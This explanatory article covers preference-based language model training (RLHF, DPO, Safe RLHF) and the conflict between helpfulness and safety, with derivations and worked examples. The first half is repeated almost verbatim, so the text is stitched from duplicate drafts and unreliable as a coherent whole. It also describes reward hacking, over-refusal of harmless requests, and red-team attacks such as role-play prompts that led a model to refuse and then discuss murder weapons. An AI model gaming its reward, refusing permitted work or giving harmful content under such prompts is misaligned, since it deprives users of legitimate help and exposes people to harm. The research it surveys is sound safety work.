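# Balancing helpfulness and safety in language model training: preference-based methods compared with constrained reinforcement learning

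## How models learn from preferences, and why two objectives conflict

A large language model is first trained on an enormous body of writing to predict how a text continues. Developers who want an assistant then train it further to be helpful, meaning that its answers serve the person who asked, and harmless, or safe, meaning that its answers do no harm. Balancing these aims is an ongoing problem because, on some requests, a more helpful answer is less safe.

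Most developers teach models to be helpful and safe using human judgements about which of two answers is better. They differ in how they handle conflicts between the two aims. In constrained reinforcement learning, they set an explicit limit on harm and look for the most helpful model that stays within it. In other methods, the balance depends on numerical weights, how someone ranks the answers, or the training pairs. All these methods use largely the same mathematics, which starts from a comparison between two answers.

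### From preference pairs to a reward model

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label marking which response is better on a stated criterion. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, which someone has to write from scratch.

To turn comparisons into scores, researchers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response y to a prompt x a hidden score r(x, y), and makes the chance that a person prefers one response to another depend only on the gap between their scores:

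P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95% chance.

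Nobody can observe r directly, so developers train a reward model to estimate it. They usually take a copy of the language model, add a layer on top that outputs a single number, and adjust the parameters until the choices people made come out as probable as possible. With y⁺ for the preferred response in a pair and y⁻ for the other, that means minimising the average of

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

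which is small when y⁺ scores well above y⁻ and large when the order is wrong.

Because the formula uses only differences between rewards, comparisons never fix the absolute level of the reward. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. This hardly matters for helpfulness, but it matters a good deal for safety, because setting a limit on harm requires knowing where unacceptable harm begins. Comparisons can't locate that threshold, no matter how many are collected, so someone has to label individual responses as safe or unsafe.

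### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model to retrain the language model. Researchers call the language model being trained a policy, and write π(y|x) for the probability that it answers prompt x with response y. In each round of training, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), shifts probability towards the high-scoring responses.

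Without a brake, this loop tends to go wrong. The reward model is only an estimate, most accurate on text like the text in its training data, and a policy can gain reward by moving to stranger text where the estimate fails. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, describe the symptom: expected reward climbs while the actual quality of the responses falls. The standard remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from a fixed reference model, normally the model as it stood before this stage. The quantity to maximise becomes

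average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two models are identical, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that are rare under the reference model. The coefficient β sets how strongly the penalty counts. The penalty keeps the policy near the reference model whether or not that model's answers are harmful, so if the reference model often gives harmful answers, the penalty discourages the policy from moving away from them.

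### The best policy in closed form

This objective has an exact solution, and Rafailov and colleagues set out the derivation in full. Take a single prompt x. The policy should maximise the average, over its own responses, of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation, of the average of

log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β

Since r(x, y)/β is the same as log exp(r(x, y)/β), the two terms merge into one logarithm:

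log [ π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)) ]

The expression under π(y|x) is almost a probability distribution over responses, except that its values need not add up to 1. Let Z(x) be their sum over all responses. Dividing by Z(x) gives a proper distribution:

π_best(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In terms of π_best, the quantity to minimise is KL(π ‖ π_best) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, so only the KL term needs to be minimised. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the minimum is at π = π_best.

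The best policy gives each response its reference probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. For safety, this means that any response the reference model can give, including a harmful one, keeps a nonzero probability as long as its reward is finite. The derivation works for any reward, so a developer can also use one that combines helpfulness and harm and get the resulting policy from the same formula. However, the proof assumes that the policy can be any distribution, and a real network only approximates the best policy after a finite amount of training.

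### Direct preference optimization

Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write, far too many to add up, so the formula does not by itself produce a trained model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets round this by running the formula backwards. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π_best(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The awkward term β log Z(x) is the same for every response to a given prompt. Bradley-Terry only uses the gap between two rewards, so when this expression goes into the Bradley-Terry formula the term cancels:

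P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( β log[π_best(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log[π_best(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)] )

The probability of a human choice now depends on nothing but two language models. A developer can replace π_best with the policy in training and fit it to the labelled pairs directly, just as one would fit a reward model, by minimising the average of

−log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

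Each training step on the DPO loss raises the probability of the preferred response, y⁺, and lowers that of the other, y⁻. The step is larger for pairs that the policy orders wrongly, where its implied reward, β log(π/π_ref), is higher for y⁻ than for y⁺. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

DPO is attractive largely for practical reasons. Chittepu and colleagues note that PPO needs several models in memory at once (the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a critic model) and is sensitive to its settings. DPO needs only two models and no sampling during training, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that it also trains more stably. In the original experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO beat PPO at controlling the sentiment of generated text and matched or improved on it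 in summarization and single-turn dialogue. Those models are small by current standards, and none of the three tasks involves a conflict between helpfulness and safety. Plain DPO also uses one label for each pair of responses, so the data can express only one notion of which response is better.

### Where the two aims part

A single notion of a good answer may not be enough. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) considers a user who asks how to synthesise methamphetamine. A detailed, step-by-step answer is helpful, because it is accurate and thorough, but also extremely harmful. A reward model fitted to helpfulness alone should score it near the top, and by the closed form the best policy then multiplies its probability by a correspondingly large factor.

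The opposite failure is easy to produce. An assistant that answers every question with "I don't know", write Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) in *Constitutional AI*, "would be harmless, but of course it would also be completely useless." It would still get a perfect score on a test that measured only harm. Their own earlier assistant had this problem to some extent. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how it was trained on separate preference data for helpfulness and harmlessness. The assistant often refused controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. Bai and colleagues traced this to the preference labels, because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive responses to harmful prompts.

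That diagnosis suggests that developers create part of the conflict themselves. If labellers prefer an explained refusal or safe guidance to a flat refusal, a safe model can also be fairly useful. I doubt this can remove the conflict, though, because the methamphetamine recipe still follows the user's instruction more closely than even the best safe reply.

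## How models learn from preferences, and why two objectives conflict

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, using an enormous body of writing. To make it an assistant, they train it further to give answers that are helpful, meaning they serve the person who asked, and harmless, or safe, meaning they do no harm. Balancing these aims is an ongoing problem because, on some requests, a more helpful answer is less safe.

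Most developers teach models to be helpful and safe through human judgements about which of two answers is better. They differ in how they resolve conflicts between the two aims. In constrained reinforcement learning, they set an explicit limit on harm and look for the most helpful model that stays within it. In other methods, the balance depends on numerical weights, the way someone ranks the answers, or the training pairs. All these methods use largely the same mathematics, which starts from a comparison between two answers.

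### From preference pairs to a reward model

A preference pair consists of one prompt, two responses to it, and a label marking which response is better on a stated criterion. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that these relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, which someone has to write from scratch.

To turn comparisons into scores, researchers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response y to a prompt x a hidden score r(x, y), and makes the chance that a person prefers one response to another depend only on the gap between their scores:

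P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If the scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring response has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 3, it has a 95% chance.

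Nobody can observe r directly, so developers train a reward model to estimate it. They usually take a copy of the language model, add a layer on top that outputs a single number, and adjust the parameters until the choices people made come out as probable as possible. With y⁺ for the preferred response in a pair and y⁻ for the other, that means minimising the average of

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

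which is small when y⁺ scores well above y⁻ and large when the order is wrong.

The formula uses only differences between rewards, so comparisons can't determine a reward's absolute level. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. This hardly matters for helpfulness, but it matters a good deal for safety, because setting a limit on harm requires knowing the level at which harm becomes unacceptable. Comparisons can't establish that level, however many are collected, so someone has to label individual responses as safe or unsafe.

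### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model to retrain the language model. Researchers call the model being trained a policy, and write π(y|x) for the probability that it answers prompt x with response y. In each round of training, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), updates the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.

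Without a brake, this loop tends to go wrong. The reward model is only an estimate, most accurate on text like the text in its training data, and a policy can gain reward by moving to stranger text where the estimate fails. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, describe the symptom: expected reward climbs while the actual quality of the responses falls. The standard remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from a fixed reference model, normally the model as it stood before this stage. The quantity to maximise becomes

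average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that are rare under the reference model. The coefficient β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. The penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model, even if the reference model often gives harmful answers.

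### The best policy in closed form

This objective has an exact solution, and Rafailov and colleagues set out the derivation in full. Take a single prompt x. The policy should maximise the average, over its own responses, of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation, of the average of

log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β

Since r(x, y)/β is the same as log exp(r(x, y)/β), the two terms merge into one logarithm:

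log [ π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)) ]

The expression under π(y|x) is almost a probability distribution over responses, except that its values need not add up to 1. Let Z(x) be their sum over all responses. Dividing by Z(x) gives a proper distribution:

π_best(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In terms of π_best, the quantity to minimise is KL(π ‖ π_best) − log Z(x), where Z(x) does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the minimum is at π = π_best.

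So the best policy gives each response its reference probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. This has two consequences for safety. First, any response the reference model can give keeps a nonzero probability, however low its finite reward. Second, the derivation works for any reward, so a developer can replace r with a mixture of helpfulness and harm and use the same formula to find the resulting policy. However, the proof assumes that the policy can be any distribution, and a real network after a finite amount of training only approximates the best policy.

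### Direct preference optimization

Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write, far too many to add up, so the formula does not by itself produce a trained model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets round this by running the formula backwards. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π_best(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The awkward term β log Z(x) is the same for every response to a given prompt. Bradley-Terry only uses the gap between two rewards, so when this expression goes into the Bradley-Terry formula the term cancels:

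P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( β log[π_best(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log[π_best(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)] )

The probability of a human choice now depends on nothing but two language models. A developer can replace π_best with the policy in training and fit it to the labelled pairs directly, just as one would fit a reward model, by minimising the average of

−log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

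Each DPO training step raises the probability of the preferred response, y⁺, relative to the rejected one, y⁻. The step is larger for pairs that the policy orders wrongly, where its implied reward, β log(π/π_ref), is higher for y⁻ than for y⁺. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

DPO's appeal is largely practical. Chittepu and colleagues note that PPO needs several models in memory at once (the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a critic) and is sensitive to its settings. DPO needs only two models and no sampling during training, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits it with more stable training. In the original experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO beat PPO at controlling the sentiment of generated text and matched or improved on it in summarization and single-turn dialogue.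 Those models are small by current standards, and the experiments did not test the trade-off between helpfulness and safety. Plain DPO uses one label per pair of responses, so it learns a single notion of which response is better.

### Where the two aims part

One notion of a better answer may not be enough. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to synthesise methamphetamine. A step-by-step answer that is accurate and thorough is helpful but also extremely harmful. A reward model fitted to helpfulness alone should score it near the top, and by the closed form the best policy then multiplies its probability by a correspondingly large factor.

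The opposite failure is easy to produce. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) notes that an assistant that answers every question with "I don't know" "would be harmless, but of course it would also be ..." It would get a perfect score on a test that measured only harm. The group's earlier assistant, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), had this problem to some extent. It often refused controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. Bai and colleagues traced this to the labels, in which crowdworkers had rewarded evasive responses to harmful prompts.

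That diagnosis suggests that developers create part of the conflict. If labellers favour replies that decline and explain why over flat refusals, a safe model can also be fairly useful. But better labels probably cannot remove the conflict altogether, because the methamphetamine recipe still follows the user's instruction more closely than even a very good safe reply.

Training on both kinds of data together does not resolve the conflict either. In *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train a model on a plain mixture of helpfulness and safety data. The model refused to write a harmless piece of code but still produced harmful content elsewhere. In *Equilibrate RLHF*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) added increasing amounts of safety data to about 260,000 general training examples. Safety did not improve consistently, and general ability tended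 to decline. They call the result "over safe" as opposed to "truly safe". The symptom is usually called over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. Their example involves two drugs with similar names: acetaminophen, an ordinary painkiller, and acetomorphine, which is heroin.

The conflict appears in reward models, before any policy training. For *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 reward models, some on helpfulness pairs, some on harmlessness pairs and some on both. On one benchmark, the harmlessness-only models chose correctly 98.7% of the time when the correct response was a refusal, but 5.8% of the time when it was an answer. The mixed models, trained on both aims, often did worse than the specialists. Among items that at least one specialist got right, the mixed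 models got 57% right on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. This is a strict comparison, since two specialists with opposite habits can together get nearly every item right, and the models came from the small GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families. Still, the researchers also found a mechanism for the conflict. Nearly half of the neurons they linked to the two aims were shared, and replacing the activity of these neurons in a mixed model with activity from one specialist or the other pushed the model in opposite directions.

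### Data that keep the judgements apart

Scoring helpfulness and harm separately requires people to judge them separately. Researchers at Peking University built two datasets for this purpose, alongside their work on constrained training.

To build the BeaverTails dataset, Ji and colleagues took prompts that earlier researchers had written to provoke bad behaviour and had Alpaca-7B, a small open model, answer each several times. More than 70 crowdworkers first checked each question-answer pair as a whole against 14 categories of harm, marking it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked the responses to each prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, always placing safe responses above unsafe ones in the harmlessness ranking. The larger release has 333,963 safety labels on 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs, about 55% of them "unsafe", and 361,903 comparisons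 for each of the two criteria.

The labels are noisy. Crowdworkers agreed with each other on 82% of safety labels but on only 62% of helpfulness comparisons and 61% of harmlessness comparisons, where random choices would agree about 50% of the time. The helpfulness rankings train a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels together train a cost model, which scores harm and classifies a response as unsafe if its score is above zero. Errors in either model's scores carry over to any method that uses them. On test data, the cost model classified responses correctly as safe or unsafe 96% of the time and ranked pairs of responses correctly 74% of the time.

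The successor dataset, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), grades harm more finely, with 19 categories and three levels of severity. Minor harm is short-lived and can be put right without outside help, while severe harm affects whole groups and requires national or international resources. The dataset has 265,000 question-answer pairs with safety labels, from 44,600 prompts, most of them generated by language models. Humans and AI systems annotated the data jointly. The dataset also has 166,800 preference comparisons. In some, annotators judged helpfulness and safety separately, and in others they weighed the trade-off themselves and gave a single overall verdict.

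In two studies, models trained with separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness did better on both than models trained on a single composite ranking. BeaverTails used GPT-4 to compare each kind of model with the original Alpaca-7B. The model trained with separate scores and a constraint beat Alpaca-7B on helpfulness in 86% of comparisons and on harmlessness in 83%, while the model trained on a composite ranking did so in 65% and 69%. PKU-SafeRLHF found smaller gains in the same direction. Both studies also changed the training algorithm, so neither isolates the effect of the labels.

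### Four responses to one prompt

We can calculate the trade-off exactly in a toy example. Someone asks for something dangerous, and the reference model has only four possible responses, each with probability 25%. Response A is safe and helpful, explaining the dangers and meeting any legitimate need behind the question. B is a bare refusal, C gives full and accurate instructions, and D gives harmful advice of poor quality. With β = 1, the closed form multiplies each 25% by exp(reward) and rescales the results to sum to 100%.

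| Response | Reward | Cost | exp(reward) | Helpfulness-only policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, safe and helpful | 2 | −1 | 7.39 | 24% |
| B, refusal | 0 | −2 | 1.00 | 3% |
| C, harmful and detailed | 3 | +2 | 20.09 | 64% |
| D, harmful and poor | 1 | +1 | 2.72 | 9% |

The four values of exp(reward) add up to 31.19, and C's share is 20.09/31.19, or 64%. Training for helpfulness alone raises the chance of an unsafe response from 50% to 73% and the average cost from 0 to about 1.07. The KL penalty does little to prevent this. Doubling β to 2 still leaves C at 46%, and an infinite β only restores the reference model, which gives an unsafe response half the time.

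Training on cost alone, with −cost as the reward, has the opposite problem. The model then refuses 70% of the time and gives A only 26% of the time, although A is also safe. Neither policy makes A its most likely answer, though a developer would presumably want A.

### Four ways to strike the balance

Researchers have proposed four broad remedies. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) uses constrained reinforcement learning to maximise reward subject to a limit on cost. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trains a range of models, each with different fixed weights on the objectives, so that users can choose among them. Zhang and colleagues merge helpfulness and safety into one ranking of responses and train on that. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) introduces SACPO, which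 keeps the safety constraint but tries to meet it with losses like DPO's, training on one objective after the other.

Chittepu and colleagues contrast constrained methods with "preference-based balancing", a loose category in which they place Zhang and colleagues' method (BFPO), SACPO, Equilibrate RLHF and *Rewarded soups* (2023). Rewarded soups averages the parameters of models already fine-tuned on different rewards. Equilibrate RLHF works mainly by choosing safety data and masking parts of the training signal, and Tan and colleagues apply the mask to PPO as well as to DPO. SACPO fits the category least well, because Wachi and colleagues start from a constrained problem, maximizing reward subject to a safety threshold, much as Safe RLHF does. Safe RLHF itself learns both its reward and its cost from human preferences. The methods differ in where they fix the balance between helpfulness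 and safety, and knowing that a method uses preference data tells a reader little about that.

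## Constrained reinforcement learning: a limit on harm

One argument for constrained reinforcement learning is that people state safety requirements as limits. In *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) describes an operator who wants a model to help with no more than a small share of harmful requests and to refuse no more than a small share of legitimate ones. A developer who instead uses a weight to combine a helpfulness score and a harm score gets what Han calls "a point on a safety-helpfulness curve that nobody chose". The developer can't tell from the weight how safe the model will be, and has to train a model, test it and try again.

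Proponents also want annotators to judge helpfulness and harm separately. Dai and colleagues, who brought constrained reinforcement learning to language models with Safe RLHF, argue that frequent conflict between the two aims makes "their mixture into a single training objective unreliable". An annotator who gives one overall verdict on two responses has to weigh one aim against the other, and different annotators will weigh them differently. With separate verdicts, annotators only describe the responses, and the developer sets the limit on how much harm is acceptable.

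### Constrained Markov decision processes

The formal framework is older than language models. A Markov decision process describes an agent that moves between states by taking actions and collects a reward at each step. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually counting later rewards for less. A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more costs, each with its own limit b. The task is then to

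maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ b

for every cost. Policies that meet all the limits are called feasible, and the solution is the feasible policy with the most reward.

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and an action is the choice of the next token (a word or part of a word). Safe RLHF assigns the reward and cost scores only when the response is complete, so each response y to a prompt x has one reward, r(x, y), and one cost, c(x, y). The totals over time then reduce to averages over responses.

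### Two separate judgements

Annotation for Safe RLHF follows the two-stage scheme of the BeaverTails dataset. Annotators first label each answer as safe or unsafe, then compare answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They base the safety label on 14 categories of harm, which include violence, self-harm and child abuse, but also privacy violations, misinformation and controversial political topics. For the prompt "How to become a serial killer", annotators prefer a complete and well-organised answer for helpfulness and a refusal that mentions the legal risks for harmlessness. Only the refusal is labelled safe. Each prompt has three to six responses, which gives 3 to 15 pairs.

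To test whether judging helpfulness and safety separately helps, Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers give a single overall preference on responses from the first round of training. Crowdworkers agreed on 61.65% of these overall judgements, compared with 69.00% of helpfulness judgements and 66.53% of safety judgements. When the researchers checked a tenth of the labels, they approved at least 90% of the separate judgements but fewer than 80% of the overall ones.

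These differences support the proponents' argument, but they are fairly small, and the agreement figures may not hold elsewhere. In BeaverTails, crowdworkers agreed on each separate criterion only about as often as they did on Safe RLHF's overall judgement. Early consultations also showed that crowdworkers could struggle to separate the criteria, so the researchers wrote two guides full of examples. They kept only 70 of about 200 candidates after a qualifying test.

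### A cost model with a meaningful zero

The reward model learns from the helpfulness comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss. The cost model needs something more, because comparisons alone can't establish where unacceptable harm begins. Write y₁ for the more harmful response in a pair and y₂ for the other, and let s be +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The cost model minimises the average over pairs of

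−log σ(c(x, y₁) − c(x, y₂)) − log σ(s₁ · c(x, y₁)) − log σ(s₂ · c(x, y₂))

The first term is the usual ranking loss, with higher costs for more harmful responses. The other two are classification terms that push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. If the model gives an unsafe response a cost of +2, its classification term is 0.13, but if the model gives it −2, the term is 2.13.

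Dai and colleagues show that the classification terms also fit the Bradley-Terry model. A hypothetical response y₀ exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe has a cost of zero. An unsafe response y should be judged more harmful than y₀, and the model gives this a probability of σ(c(x, y) − 0), or σ(c(x, y)). A safe response should be judged less harmful than y₀, which has a probability of σ(−c(x, y)). Both probabilities equal σ(s · c(x, y)), which appears in the loss. A safety label therefore works like a comparison with y₀, without anyone having to write y₀.

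The combination seems to matter. Training improved harmlessness much less when the researchers used the output of an ordinary safety classifier as the cost. A classifier is trained only to separate safe responses from unsafe ones, whereas the ranking term also gives the policy a signal about which of two unsafe responses is worse.

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue that the ranking term can outweigh the safety labels, because five responses to a prompt yield ten comparisons but only five labels. A safe response could then score above zero, which counts as unsafe, merely because it is slightly worse than other safe responses. The loss above appears to avoid this problem because it includes both labels with every pair, so a response that appears in four pairs has its label counted four times. Their other complaint, that the cost model reacts to alarming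 words, is more convincing. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the response says that this isn't realistic without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith. The Safe RLHF cost model scored that response at 0.80, and so as unsafe.

### From every response to the average response

Safe RLHF starts from a strict requirement, the per-response constraint:

maximise average reward, subject to c(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every response y

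Dai and colleagues then give this up, because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee anything about every possible response. The closed form from the previous section shows one reason, since with finite scores it never brings the probability of an unsafe response down to zero. They replace the requirement with an expected-cost constraint:

average cost + d ≤ 0

The developer chooses the offset d. With d = 0, the average cost must be zero or less. With d = 3, it must be −3 or less, which leaves less room for harmful responses.

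The right limit depends on the cost model and on the model being trained. In one comparison, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) reports using Safe RLHF with a limit of −4 for a Llama model and +0.8 for a Qwen model. The Llama model already had a low average cost before training, while the Qwen model needed a more permissive limit. A limit of +0.8 allows the average cost to be on the unsafe side of zero. Developers who fit the limit to the starting model are no longer enforcing one standard of acceptable harm, which weakens the argument that a limit clearly defines how safe a model must be.

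### A price that moves during training

To enforce the limit, Safe RLHF uses the Lagrangian method, a standard technique for constrained optimization. It attaches a price λ, the Lagrange multiplier, to cost above the limit:

average reward − λ · (average cost + d)

Training changes the policy to increase this quantity and changes λ, which can't be negative, to decrease it. When the average cost is above the limit, the bracket is positive and λ rises. When the average cost is below the limit, the bracket is negative and λ falls. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as "a learned price of constraint violation".

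In each step, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score them. A moving average of recent costs provides an estimate of the policy's average cost, and λ changes according to

ln λ_new = ln λ + α · λ · (average cost + d)

where α sets the speed. Working with the logarithm keeps λ above zero. If λ = 1, α = 0.04 and the average cost exceeds the limit by 2, then ln λ rises by 0.08 and λ becomes about 1.08.

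PPO then updates the policy, using the combined score

(reward − λ · cost) / (1 + λ)

The division stops the updates from growing with λ. When λ is 1, reward and cost have equal weight, and when λ is 9, cost has 90% of the weight. Dai and colleagues also split the KL penalty evenly between reward and cost, so that changing λ doesn't alter the penalty's strength relative to the combined score. An additional loss on ordinary instruction-following examples helps the policy retain its general abilities.

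### The constrained solution for four responses

We can now solve the four-response example with a limit on average cost. For any fixed λ, the best policy has the closed form from the previous section with r − λc in place of r, as Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, also derive. With β = 1 and equal reference probabilities, the four responses have weights of

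A: exp(2 + λ), B: exp(2λ), C: exp(3 − 2λ), D: exp(1 − λ)

Setting λ = 0 gives the helpfulness-only policy, whose average cost is 1.07, so λ must rise. At λ = 1 the average cost is −0.91, so λ should fall. The average cost is zero when λ is about 0.48.

| Response | No limit (λ = 0) | Average cost ≤ 0 (λ ≈ 0.48) | Average cost ≤ −1 (λ ≈ 1.08) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, safe and helpful | 24% | 50% | 65% |
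| B, refusal | 3% | 11% | 26% |
| C, harmful and detailed | 64% | 32% | 7% |
| D, harmful and poor | 9% | 7% | 3% |
| Unsafe in total (C or D) | 73% | 39% | 10% |

The constraint makes A the most likely response, which neither single-objective policy did. But about 39% of responses are still harmful, even though the policy meets its limit exactly. The limit applies to the average cost, so safe responses with negative costs offset harmful ones with positive costs. Each refusal, at −2, offsets one set of dangerous instructions, at +2.

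Tightening the limit to −1 reduces unsafe responses to about 10% but more than doubles refusals. The original per-response constraint would exclude C and D, leaving A at 88% and B at 12%. In this example, replacing that constraint with an average one makes the policy less safe and less likely to give the best answer.

### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues tested Safe RLHF on their reproduction of Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 52,000 examples of following instructions. They chose it partly because it gave both harmless and harmful answers, often to the same prompt. They ran the process three times, each time collecting new responses and labels and training new reward and cost models. They called the resulting language models Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. The limit on average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

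Before the second and third rounds, the researchers also red-teamed the model, trying to provoke harmful answers. They added the successful prompts to the training set. Some attacks asked the model to play a role or to list the advantages of something harmful. In other cases, the model refused but gave harmful information anyway. For example, when asked for the ideal murder weapon, Beaver-v1 said that it couldn't answer and then discussed suitable weapons.

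Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful on a set of test prompts, but only 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. Beaver-v3 also became more helpful. Its Elo ratings, which are based on wins in head-to-head comparisons, rose as follows:

| Judge | Gain in helpfulness | Gain in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +244.91 | +268.31 |
| Human evaluators | +363.86 | +237.98 |

On the usual Elo scale, a gain of 364 points means winning about 89% of comparisons, and a gain of 238 points means winning about 80%.

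These large improvements show that a model can become both safer and more helpful when it starts with plenty of room to improve on both. It's unclear how much the constraint contributed, because each round also added new labels and prompts, including attacks aimed at the model's current weaknesses, and the researchers didn't run ordinary RLHF for three rounds on the same prompts. Their main comparisons with other methods come from the first round. In that round, training on a single overall preference made the model notably more helpful but reduced harm much less than Safe RLHF did, and none of seven fixed weights on cost did as well as the moving λ.

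### Memory, money and unstable prices

Safe RLHF is expensive to run. Ordinary PPO already has what *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) calls a "Four-Model Bottleneck" in memory, and Safe RLHF adds a cost model. It also normally needs a second value model, or critic, to predict future cost separately from future reward. In the comparison on Llama and Qwen models, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* reports using four 80 GB A100 graphics processors for Safe RLHF and two for SafeDPO, which trains directly on preference pairs. Human labels add further expense, and Dai and colleagues call the financial costs "substantial".

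The penalty weight λ is also difficult to control. It responds to the average cost, but the policy takes time to adjust to each change in λ. While the policy is still unsafe, λ keeps rising, and by the time the policy meets the limit, λ may be much too high. The policy then becomes overcautious, λ drops too far, and harmful responses return. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a remedy from control engineering that reduces this overshooting. It updates λ using the size of the current violation and how quickly it is changing, as well as the accumulated violation.

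Li and colleagues explain why this is a problem in theory as well as in practice. Standard methods for adjusting a policy and a penalty weight λ together usually guarantee only that the average of the policies produced during training approaches the solution. The individual policies can keep circling the solution or even spiral away from it, so the guarantee is of little use to a developer who deploys the last model. Their "optimistic" method moves λ along twice the current gradient minus the previous one, to anticipate the next change. They prove that the last policy converges to the solution in an idealised setting where the policy can be any distribution. For a neural network, they prove that the last policy gets close to the solution under further assumptions.

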